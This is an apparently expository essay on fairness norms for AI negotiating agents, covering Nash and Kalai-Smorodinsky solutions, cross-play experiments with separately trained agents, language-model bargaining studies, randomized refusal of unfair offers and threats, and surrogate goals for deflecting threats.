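Suppose Bach is worth (4, 1) and Stravinsky (2, 2). Bach is the utilitarian choice because its total is larger, and Stravinsky is the egalitarian choice because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, which gives (3, 1.5) on average. The product of these payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also to toss a coin. Two players who follow different principles of fairness may therefore end up at different concerts.

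Impartial norms can still rule out some demands. Suppose the only two efficient outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11). Under an impartial norm, (1, 11) is as good as its mirror image (11, 1), and both players do better at (15, 10) than at (11, 1). The second player therefore can't defend demanding (1, 11) on impartial grounds. A commitment to accept only impartial norms narrows a dispute in this way, but it doesn't settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky.

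The choice of norm can also make a large difference in ordinary negotiations. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) uses two collections of human negotiations over a few indivisible items to test software that recommends settlements. One of its standards is that each party should get at least a proportional share. On a scale where a party values everything on the table at 1, the Nash solution fell short of this standard by 0.397 in one collection and 0.635 in the other. Singh's own method fell short by at most 0.009 and gave up 1 to 3 per cent of joint welfare. Singh designed the method to meet this standard, so its success is unsurprising, but the Nash solution's shortfalls suggest that a negotiator bound to it would often make proposals that a believer in proportional shares considers unfair. With indivisible items, there may also be no allocation that both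 parties prefer to walking away, in which case the Nash solution doesn't exist.

### Experiments with separately trained agents

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation could handle normative disagreement. Their experiments used lookup tables and small neural networks, which are far simpler than today's language models. Each agent knew the other's rewards, so private information about what the other side wanted could not have caused any failure.

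They used two algorithms. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behaviour while accounting for how the adjustment will affect what its opponent learns next, and the developer does not specify a fairness norm. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), the developer specifies one as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the two players together. The agent learns one policy that maximises this score and another that minimises the opponent's reward. It switches temporarily to the second whenever it judges that the opponent has profited by departing from the first.

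Two of the four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, had an obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both therefore do best if each takes only coins of its own colour.

The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky with the payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other was a new variant of the Coin Game. In it, the players can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player whose colour matches a "Disagreement coin" can take it. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff. Under a norm that also penalizes inequality, the disadvantaged player could occasionally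 take a Disagreement coin without punishment.

Stastny and colleagues then compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they meet agents from a separate training run. They scored outcomes from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for an outcome that was ideal under at least one of the norms in the experiment. Agents therefore lost points only for failing to work together, whichever norm they followed.

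In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they had trained on the same norm, and much worse when they had trained on different norms. Agents trained with LOLA had this problem even though no one had chosen a norm for them. In Bach or Stravinsky, some training runs settled on one concert and some on the other. Every agent coordinated with its training partner, but agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. A developer that tested a negotiator only against copies of itself would not have noticed the problem.

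The amTFT agents failed for two reasons. In Bach or Stravinsky, they did not treat a different norm as defection, but they also had no way to respond to it, so the mismatch continued. In the Coin Game variant, they sometimes mistook an opponent's impartial norm for cheating and punished it.

For these results, Stastny and colleagues discarded training runs in which a supposedly utilitarian pair had learned the egalitarian outcome, or in which no agent became competent at collecting coins. With LOLA, almost all the agents in the Coin Game variant ended up close to the egalitarian outcome, so they disagreed little about norms and the extra loss was small. The clearest evidence comes from the amTFT agents, whose norms the experimenters had set.

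### Accepting more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues proposed giving an agent a set of acceptable norms instead of a single one. They call such an agent norm-adaptive because it can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version of amTFT starts with one norm from its set. If the opponent appears to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from the set. If the opponent is breaking every norm the agent recognises, the agent punishes it as before. The agent checks for normative disagreement first so that it does not punish an opponent that merely has a different idea of fairness.

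The table below gives the scores in the Coin Game variant. The inequity-averse norm is the total reward minus a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards.

| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian only | Second player: inequity-averse only | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
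| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When each player followed a single norm and the two norms differed, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player followed which norm. The worked example suggests that in the low-scoring case, each player followed the norm that favoured it, so the disadvantaged player took Disagreement coins and the other punished it. In the high-scoring case, each player probably followed the norm that favoured its opponent, so neither had anything to punish. When the first player in the low-scoring case accepted either norm, the score rose to 0.91.

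In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no norm in common, because then their draws could never match. If they share at least one norm, repeated random draws will eventually put both agents on the same one, and then neither has a reason to draw again. If both agents accept the same two norms and redraw after each mismatch, they match half the time, so on average they fail once before they succeed. If each accepts two norms but they share only one, they match on a quarter of the draws and fail three times on average.

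A developer could shorten the search by giving more weight to norms that counterparts are likely to hold. This requires some knowledge of the counterparts but no explicit agreement with their developers, so it is more realistic for a developer acting alone than getting every rival to adopt the same formula.

### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts more norms is more likely to reach a deal, but its counterpart can exploit this flexibility. In these experiments, an agent that accepts both norms follows the inequity-averse norm whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that one. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness, meaning the ability to cooperate with many kinds of counterpart, and exploitability.

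In the worked example, suppose each developer must decide whether its negotiator will insist on its favourite norm or accept either one. If both accept either, let them settle on (5, 10) or (6.67, 6.67) with equal probability, and ignore the time it takes. The average payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B accepts either norm | B insists on Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts either norm** | 5.83, 8.33 | 5, 10 |
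| **A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.67, 6.67 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. A gains by insisting if it thinks B's chance of insisting is below one seventh, and B gains by insisting if it thinks A's chance is below one fifth. Stastny and colleagues say that widening an agent's set of norms makes neither party worse off and may help both. This holds when the counterpart is committed to a single norm, since the alternative is then no deal. Against a flexible counterpart, an agent may do better with a narrow set.

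They also show that if each norm is an equilibrium and each party follows its own favourite, neither can get more than it would have got under the other's favourite norm. In the example, the limit is 5 for A and 6.67 for B. If A could get more than 5 by following its own policy while B followed the Nash norm, A would have had a reason to abandon the Nash norm, so that norm would not have been an equilibrium. A policy that beats this limit against a range of counterparts must therefore be exploitable by some of them.

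The result can also be far below the limit. Each agent's policy may be ideal against an agent with the same norm, but may permanently punish any departure from that norm. When two such agents with different norms meet, each eventually sees the other depart and begins to punish it. From then on, neither gets more than it could have secured against an opponent that was trying only to harm it. A developer that binds its negotiator to a fair division must therefore also decide how harshly the negotiator will respond to agents with other norms. One way to soften the response is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time.

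Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss the axioms themselves and reason their way to a common norm. They also point out that, besides welfare functions, parties may disagree about facts or probabilities, and a set of fairness formulas doesn't help with those disagreements.

### Language models with instructions to be fair

In a more recent test with language models, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two agents bargain over road space, one representing self-driving vehicles and the other representing vehicles with human drivers. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They bargained for up to five rounds, and in each round both agents publicly claimed a share of the road. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, each agent received its claim and any remainder went unused.

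Every round after the first reduced the value of the outcome by 10 per cent. If the agents had not agreed after five rounds, each group received a share in proportion to its traffic density, discounted to about 66 per cent of its initial value. Groups that failed to agree therefore lost about a third of what an immediate proportional split would have been worth, a much milder penalty than the total loss in the worked example.

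Zhou and colleagues told aggressive agents to get as much of the road as possible, even at the other group's expense, and told fair agents to look for a division that was fair to both groups. They tested four pairings of these objectives at 45 combinations of traffic density, running each case three times with background information about traffic flow and safety and three times without it. This made 1,080 trials in total, so each pairing had 135 trials with the information and 135 without it.

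| Pairing | Agreement with traffic information | Agreement without it | Average rounds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% | 29.6% | 3.77 |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 54.8% | 70.4% | 2.82 |
| Only the self-driving vehicles' agent fair | 83.7% | 85.9% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.3% | 100% | 1.10 |

A companion paper by the same researchers, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), reports 750 agreements in 1,080 trials, or 69.4 per cent. It uses the same model and design and reports matching agreement rates, so it is not independent confirmation. The overall rate also means little by itself, because it averages over pairings with very different results.

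Fair agents agreed more often than aggressive agents but sometimes left road space unused. With traffic information, 98 of the 134 agreements between fair agents used more than 80 per cent of the road, compared with 42 of the 43 agreements between aggressive agents. But because aggressive agents agreed less often, only 31 per cent of all their trials ended in an agreement that used this much of the road, compared with 73 per cent for fair agents.

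Symmetry did not help the aggressive agents reach agreement. When the two groups had equal traffic densities, aggressive pairs agreed in only 1 of 15 trials, compared with 42 of 120 when the densities differed. This is compatible with the theory, since symmetry makes impartial norms lead to the same division, and these agents were not instructed to follow an impartial norm. But it shows that an obvious midpoint is not enough to produce agreement when both sides try to get as much as they can.

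In one failed negotiation in *Sharing the Road*, the self-driving vehicles' agent lowered its claim from 85 to 65 per cent over five rounds, but this concession was wasted because the other agent raised its claim from 30 to 50 per cent. The claims added up to 115 per cent in every round. In all 330 failed negotiations in the companion paper, an agent raised its claim at least once after the other had pressed or dismissed it, but this happened in only 20 of the 750 successful ones. Failed negotiations lasted longer, which gave agents more opportunity to do this, so the difference doesn't show that these increases caused the failures.

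The fair objective helped less when only the human drivers' agent had it. With the traffic information, this agent justified a larger claim by arguing that human drivers react more slowly and need larger safety gaps. Without the information, agreement in this pairing rose from 54.8 to 70.4 per cent. An agent told to be fair must still decide what fairness requires, and relevant facts can support a larger demand as easily as a smaller one. A commitment to a stated formula would give the agent less discretion.

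These trials provide little evidence about normative disagreement between developers. Both fair agents were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, so their 99 per cent agreement rate resembles self-play more than cross-play. Zhou and colleagues also caution that they tested a single model with few repetitions, and that other models or instructions may give different results. A stronger test would pair models from different companies, each with a different fairness formula, and set a larger penalty for failing to agree.

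### What one-sided fairness costs

The higher agreement rates with one fair agent do not show that the fair side did well. Under the traffic rules, an agent can secure a deal by claiming very little. An increase in agreement from 32 to 84 per cent could reflect sensible compromise, surrender, or both.

Other studies suggest that accommodating negotiators do worse. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five leading models haggled with one another over consumer goods. Models that opened with an aggressive price and then made measured concessions did better than accommodating ones. The study covered only one kind of good and one bargaining procedure, and openness may help more when negotiators bargain over several issues.

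Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that language models making offers in the ultimatum game gave up a large share of the total payoff, and even more when the other player was human. This could come from generosity or from misjudging what the other player would accept, but either way it reduces the principal's payoff. A developer considering binding its negotiator to a fair division would need to know which explanation is correct.

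Instructions are also an unreliable way to impose a norm. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes 2,700 simulated ultimatum games in which agents had different beliefs about how to treat others, such as fair, greedy or selfless ones. In a smaller follow-up with four newer models, the effect of these beliefs varied by model, and selfless proposers did not always keep the small share their belief implied. GPT-5.4 nano had acceptance rates as low as 30 per cent in some pairings with a selfless agent, while the other three models nearly always stayed at 80 per cent or above.

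### Where models' default fairness comes from

Language models often divide things evenly without being told to, but an even division need not satisfy any of the four norms. If A needs most of the water and B needs most of the firewood, splitting both equally leaves each side worse off than a trade would. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that two negotiating models asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds. Nearly half of these rounds ended in an outcome the pair could have improved on. The models appeared to use equal division as a shortcut, and did not ask what the other side needed.

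*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports a similar gap between reaching a deal and reaching a good one. Across 160 buying and selling tasks, the model that most often reached the Pareto frontier did so 21.2 per cent of the time, and the best models reached deals that were both efficient and fair only about 8 per cent of the time. The fairness test was lenient, since an efficient split of 72 to 28 would have passed.

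The default also seems to weaken when the parties' positions differ a lot. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that valued the good almost equally behaved symmetrically, even though one could have gained by acting selfishly. When their valuations differed a lot, they switched abruptly to selfish play. If this holds more widely, the default is least dependable in asymmetric bargaining, where the parties most need a common norm.

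Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and are then trained further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. Singh attributes their fairness in bargaining to pretraining and cites *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models in an ultimatum game and an open-ended bargaining game. However, separating the effects of the two stages requires comparing the same model before and after the later training, because a finished model's play reflects both.

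*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models with and without later training in 120 pairs, measuring how well they predicted people's choices, not how they would play. It used more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The models without later training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining. In one-shot games, the models with later training predicted better about four times as often as those without it.

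Shapira and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining gives models a "normative bias", which leads them to predict that people will do what people approve of, and to underestimate bluffing and retaliation. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that pretraining alone explains the fairness of finished models, since a model can predict fair behaviour without being fair. A negotiator with this bias may also misjudge how a counterpart will react to a firm demand.

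Later training can change how a model divides things. Singh cites a 2017 study in which training negotiators to maximise their own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides' results. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of either self-interested or moral choices. The self-interested version maximised its own payoff in most situations. The moral version consistently proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game but accepted only 49% of the offers it received.

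## Refusing unfair offers some of the time

A negotiator that follows a fairness norm also needs a policy for offers that fall short of it. If it refuses all of them, it may never reach a deal with a counterpart whose norm differs slightly, but accepting all of them gives counterparts no reason to offer a fair share. Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

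### How the rule developed

Yudkowsky set out the underlying idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players score 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if neither ever does. If one player always cooperates and the other defects once, they score 9 and 14 respectively. Yudkowsky argued that the first player should refuse this arrangement, even though 9 is better than 8, because an opponent who could predict acceptance would never settle for 12 each.

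But the other player may honestly believe that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting that split would reward people for skewing their idea of fairness. Accepting (10, 11) would not, because the other player gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to an equal split. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

This requires an outcome that is worse for both sides. A simple offer to divide a sum may not include one, but random refusal creates one. In *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction, Yudkowsky describes children learning to divide 12 sweets. A child who is offered 5 of them accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the child who tried to keep 7 gets slightly less than 6 on average. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) explains this rule and applies it to threats.

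### The formula and its cost

Suppose B demands a share x that is larger than F, B's fair share according to A's norm. A accepts with a probability p slightly below F/x. If B gets nothing after a refusal, its expected payoff is px, which is slightly less than F.

If A thinks an even split of 100 units is fair and B demands 60, A accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or five sixths. B expects just under 50 and A expects about 33 (five sixths of 40). About one deal in six fails. The cost rises as the two norms move apart:

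| B demands | A accepts with probability just under | B expects just under | A expects about | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.91 | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 0.56 | 50 | 6 | 44 |

B still expects nearly the 50 that A considers fair, so by A's standard A bears almost the whole loss. If B demands 60, then by B's standard B loses 10 and A loses about 7.

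Other policies give different results when B demands 60:

| A's policy | B expects | A expects | B's best demand if it knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 60 | 40 | Almost everything |
| Refuse every unfair offer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Accept with a probability equal to the share offered | 24 | 16 | 50 |
| Accept with a probability just under F/x | Just under 50 | 33 | 50 |

Accepting every offer gets A the most when B demands 60, but it encourages B to demand 99. A reader of Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which also encourages an even split. Samin replied that this works but makes A refuse more often than necessary. It also works only for an even split, because B's best demand would still be 50 if A thought B deserved 60.

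Random refusal also reduces what both sides lose when the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky norms clash. In the previous section's example, A considers (6.67, 6.67) fair and B insists on (5, 10). If A accepts B's terms just under two thirds of the time, A gets about 3.33 and B just under 6.67 on average, instead of both getting nothing.

### Why the probability must be below F/x

If A accepted with probability exactly F/x, B would expect 50 from any demand of 50 or more. B would lose nothing by demanding 90 and leaving A with an average of 6. A's probability of accepting therefore has to fall a little faster than F/x as the demand grows.

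A discussion under Yudkowsky's 2013 post shows what this extra penalty is for. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, proposed giving each party the share the other considers fair for it. If A believes in a 50 to 50 split and B believes it deserves 60, B gets 50, A gets 40 and 10 units are wasted. This is better for A than random refusal and no worse for B. But each party's claim about fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so B could claim that A deserves 20 without reducing its own payoff. One commenter pointed out that a slightly spiteful or even indifferent opponent might do this.

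Yudkowsky replied that the penalty must also allow for other agents who are easier to exploit. The more of them there are, the more often everyone else has to refuse unfair offers. Suppose one counterpart in ten accepts anything, the rest follow A's rule, and B can't tell them apart. Demanding 60 gains B an extra 10 from the exploitable one. The other nine must each reduce B's expected payoff by more than 1.1 to make the demand unprofitable, so they should accept about 81 per cent of the time instead of 83. For a demand of 90, the figure falls from 56 per cent to about 51.

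### What the negotiator has to know

The simple formula assumes that B gets nothing if A refuses. Yudkowsky warned that a negotiator must account for the other side's alternatives, because a penalty does no good if the other side can get the same offer from someone else. If B can get d elsewhere, A should accept with a probability below (F − d)/(x − d).

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and without a deal B would get 20 and A nothing. Splitting the remaining 80 equally makes B's fair share 60. If B demands 70, the simple formula has A accept with a probability of about 0.86. B then expects about 63, counting the 20 it gets if A refuses, so it gains by demanding more than its fair share. The corrected formula lowers the probability to 0.8, at which B expects exactly 60 and gains nothing. At any lower probability, B expects less than 60.

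A therefore needs a good estimate of B's payoffs, and B may have reasons to mislead it. Samin advises a negotiator that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse threats altogether. A negotiator with partial information can choose a probability of accepting that is low enough to be safe. The less A knows, the closer its policy comes to refusing everything, which causes more deals to fail.

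The negotiator also has to refuse when the random draw comes up "refuse", even though accepting 40 would then be better than getting nothing, so it has to commit to the rule in advance. B can't tell from a single refusal whether A drew a random number or simply disliked the offer. Commenters on Samin's post suggested publishing statistics on past responses, or being unpredictable to the other side without actually randomizing. A negotiator in a rare crisis would have no such record, and its principal might find it hard to defend a random choice when lives were at stake.

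### Repeated offers

Real negotiations often continue after a refusal, which lets B exploit the rule. An exchange under Samin's post gives the example of two people dividing $10. B demands $9, which A accepts about half the time, and offers an even split if A refuses. On average, B gets $7 and A gets $3, even though A never accepts an unfair offer more often than the one-shot rule allows.

One remedy is for A to refuse every early offer, make counteroffers, and draw a random number only when B has reached its final offer. A must then be able to commit to ending the talks if the draw goes against B. A commenter objected that B may have a legitimate reason to return with a better offer, such as learning that its alternative is worse than expected. A loses some good deals if it never reopens talks, but if it does reopen them, B can pretend to have learned something new. The commenter knew of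 no strategy that allows honest second offers without rewarding this pretence, and nobody in the exchange suggested one.

### Whether to revise one's idea of fairness

The children in *planecrash* refuse fewer offers as they play, because they come to share an idea of what is fair. Another reader asked whether a negotiator that learns from rejection in this way becomes exploitable again. It does if an opponent can change its idea of what is fair just by insisting. Suppose A thinks B deserves 50 and moves halfway towards B's figure after every failed deal. If B demands 90 three times, A's figure rises to 70, then 80, then 85.

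Samin would allow children to revise because one player may have to work harder than another, and rejections can help them discover this. He would not expect an adult bargaining with aliens to revise, and certainly not towards an asymmetric split. The reader worried that in complicated negotiations, where ideas of fairness can differ in many ways, refusing to revise could be almost as harmful as never giving in.

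It seems reasonable for A to change its estimate of the fair share in response to evidence about costs, needs or alternatives, but not because of the number of rejections alone. This is hard to do with a language model, because a counterpart can present a self-serving claim as evidence, as the human drivers' agent did in Zhou and colleagues' road-sharing experiments. If such claims can change A's estimate, B has a reason to make them, and the refusal rule will apply an estimate that B has already shifted.

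### Applying the rule to threats

Samin extends the rule to threats with a version of Chicken. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they get −100 each. Tossing a coin to decide who goes straight gives each an average of 2, which Samin treats as the fair result. If B commits to going straight, A should swerve with a probability just below 102/105, or about 97 per cent, so that B expects slightly less than 2. A then expects about −4, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did.

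A loses little by following the rule here because a crash hurts B as much as it hurts A. If B lost only 1 in a crash and A still lost 100, A would have to refuse to swerve about half the time to make the threat unprofitable, and its expected payoff would be about −50. Threats are therefore much harder to deter this way when the threatener loses little by carrying them out.

A also has to distinguish a threat from a statement of what the other side would do anyway. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own money, and refusing to pay won't change its policy. Samin accepted this point from a commenter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly distinguishes extortion, which encourages more extortion when people give in to it, from successful bargaining, which does not encourage others to do harm.

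B might try to get around the rule by making its demand impossible to change, for example by sending an employee with no authority to discuss terms. Samin's answer is that A should ignore the reason for the demand and refuse with the same probability. Another commenter raised the case of a real boulder rolling towards a car, where any driver should swerve. Samin agreed, because nobody set the boulder rolling in the expectation that the driver would swerve. A therefore has to know whether someone created an obstacle to influence A's decision, and B has a reason to hide this.

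The objection to fixed demands in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also applies to threats, since B can commit to making threats regardless of A's policy, just as A can commit to resisting them. A commenter who made this point thought cooperation between potential targets might favour resistance, but other factors might favour threats. If B's policy really is fixed, the refusal rule limits B's gains, but A still crashes some of the time.

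Samin is more optimistic because he expects capable agents to see that they gain nothing by threatening someone who follows the rule. No one in the discussion could derive this from a formal decision theory, and one participant recalled Yudkowsky calling the derivation an open problem. A comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) cites Samin's post as a reason to expect smart agents to solve the fairness problem easily. DiGiovanni, by contrast, values safe Pareto improvements partly because they don't require agreement on what is fair.

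### Several parties

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends Yudkowsky's 2013 idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The players take the outcomes that belong to every fair set and choose one that can't be improved for anyone without hurting someone else. The post proves that such an outcome exists if each player always has some acceptable response to the others and those responses vary smoothly enough.

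In one of its examples, two players would get 1 each by always cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77. This is almost a quarter less than they would get from full cooperation, but more than the zero they would get by never cooperating.

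### Bargaining solutions that resist threats

The refusal rule takes a fair division as given. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, asked how to choose one that doesn't reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* starts from the CoCo value, a solution for games in which the players can pay each other. Each player names a fallback, which is what it will do if talks fail. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the fallback outcome equally. This gives each player a reason to name a fallback that hurts the other. If B invents a way to do $1,000 of harm to A at no cost to itself, B can demand $500 for not using it.

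Diffractor concluded that a solution must give up the assumption that extra options never reduce a player's payoff. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because the other driver has to swerve. Once the car has a steering wheel, the other driver can demand that they take turns swerving.

Diffractor first suggested a fallback in which each player does the best it can for itself, given what the other does. B would then have no reason to name an action that only hurts A. But many games have several such fallbacks, and with more than two players it isn't clear what each possible coalition could secure. A commenter also argued that an updateless agent might sincerely choose to go straight if talks failed, so one can't dismiss every harsh fallback as a bluff.

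Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Suppose A can only make payments, while B chooses between two actions. The first is worth 41 to B and nothing to A, and the second is worth 30 to B and 50 to A. Under the ROSE value, A pays B just over 11 to choose the second action, so B ends up with about 41 and A with about 39. If B also had a third action, worth nothing to B and −100 to A, then under the CoCo value B would use it as a fallback and end up with 90 while A lost 10. The ROSE value would stay the same, because B would never choose the third action for its own sake.

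When both players can act, the ROSE value is the average of the results when A commits first and when B does. With more players, it averages over every possible order. Diffractor connects the two-player version to Yudkowsky's rule. Each player first refuses often enough to limit the other to the share that player would get by moving second. They then agree to avoid the waste this causes and split the amount saved equally.

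This fully protects only against unconditional harm. B can still profit from an action that hurts A only if A doesn't do what B wants, though B's profit depends on what it gains from A's compliance, not on how much damage it can do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, and players may prefer different ones. Diffractor suggested that the players bargain again over which to use and expected the amount in dispute to shrink with each round, but had not proved that it would.

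## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

A negotiator that refuses some threats has to expect the other side to carry out a few of them. A surrogate goal limits the damage by giving the other side something to threaten that the principal does not care about. The negotiator gives in as often as before, but carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal does the principal no harm.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer later developed the theory of safe Pareto improvements, of which surrogate goals are a special case.

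### Burning money instead of buying adverts

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism with an example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business if he stays. This is the default threat. If the agent refuses and Alice runs the adverts, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

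To avoid this, Bob tells his agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on such adverts. Alice can now make a surrogate threat to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. She is as likely to get her way as before, and carrying out the threat would cost her the same. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Alice's threat to burn her own money works, absurd as it sounds, because she is bargaining with the agent, and the agent wants to stop her. People would struggle to adopt a goal like this on purpose. Baumann suggests that anger at flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal for a country's success, though he calls this debatable. A developer can choose an AI system's goals much more freely than people can choose their own.

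The arrangement depends on three conditions. First, burning the money has to cost Alice as much as the adverts would. If it cost more, she would go back to the adverts, and if it cost less, she could make threats more cheaply. Second, the agent has to be equally likely to give in to either threat. Third, Alice has to believe that the agent is equally likely to give in, and she has some reason to doubt it, since Bob would prefer his agent to ignore a surrogate threat once she has made one.

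### How much harm the goal avoids

Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in lost trade, and leaving the market would cost him $300 and earn Alice $300. Out of every ten threats, the agent gives in to six, and Alice backs down from three and carries out one.

| What happens | How often | Bob's loss from a default threat | Bob's loss from a surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | 6 in 10 | $300 | $300 |
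| The agent refuses and Alice backs down | 3 in 10 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Average per threat | | $280 | $180 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob an average of $100 per threat. Alice gains $170 on average with either kind of threat (60% of $300, minus 10% of $100), so she has no reason to object. If the adverts did $100,000 of damage and nothing else changed, Bob would save $10,000 per threat, though an agent facing such a loss would probably give in more often.

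Bob still loses $180 per threat through concessions. Baumann says that a surrogate goal does not stop the target from losing resources to extortion, or a malicious agent from growing stronger on what it extorts. A surrogate goal only removes the worst outcomes, so he suggests combining it with other measures against extortion.

The saving also depends on how often the threatener chooses the surrogate. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) gives the expected benefit as p × T × P, where p is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, T is the harm it would do, and P is the probability that the threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate goal. If Alice chose the surrogate threat only eight times in ten, Bob would save 0.1 × $1,000 × 0.8, or $80 per threat on average.

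### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

If the agent treats both threats identically and they cost the same, Alice has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that she might still threaten to run the adverts. Bob could make his agent less likely to give in to default threats, but a threatener who had not understood the surrogate goal would keep making them, and the agent would refuse more of them than Bob originally wanted.

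Bob can instead make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the same effect. DiGiovanni calls a policy α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.05, Bob's agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $105 on adverts. When α is just above 1, DiGiovanni calls the policy "concession-equivalent". The agent doesn't need to dislike burning money in any deeper sense, as long as it responds to threats in this way.

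A ratio just above 1 is enough if Alice fully trusts the agent. If she doesn't, making a surrogate threat is a risk, and a higher ratio can compensate her for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is only pretending to care and will refuse every surrogate threat. As before, she carries out a quarter of the threats that the agent refuses. A surrogate threat is then worth as much to her as the $100 default threat only if it costs about $81 to carry out, a ratio of 1.24.

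The ratio rises quickly as her doubts grow, from about 1.6 if she puts the chance of pretence at 2 per cent to almost 11 at 5 per cent. At 6 per cent, she would prefer the default threat even if the surrogate threat cost her nothing. She rarely has to carry out a threat, so making it cheaper saves her little, but she loses a lot from any drop in the agent's willingness to give in. Bob could let her burn the full $100 and have his agent respond as if to a larger advertising budget. His agent would then give in more often to make up for Alice's doubts.

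A ratio above 1 also gives Alice a slight reason to demand more, so DiGiovanni calls the arrangement an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

### Why not vow never to give in?

A vow never to give in to threats would be better for Bob than the surrogate goal if it made Alice stop threatening him, because he would lose nothing instead of $180 per threat. But if she kept making threats and carried out a quarter of them, as before, he would lose $250 per threat. If she had bound herself to carry out every threat he refused, he would lose $1,000 per threat.

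The vow would also cost Alice the $170 she makes from each threat. This gives her a reason to punish Bob for making the vow, so that other targets don't do the same. Baumann points out that such a punishment would harm what the target originally valued, because only this could deter someone who has not yet changed their goals. A surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so it doesn't give her the same reason to punish Bob. Baumann thinks vows and similar measures might still turn out to be valuable.

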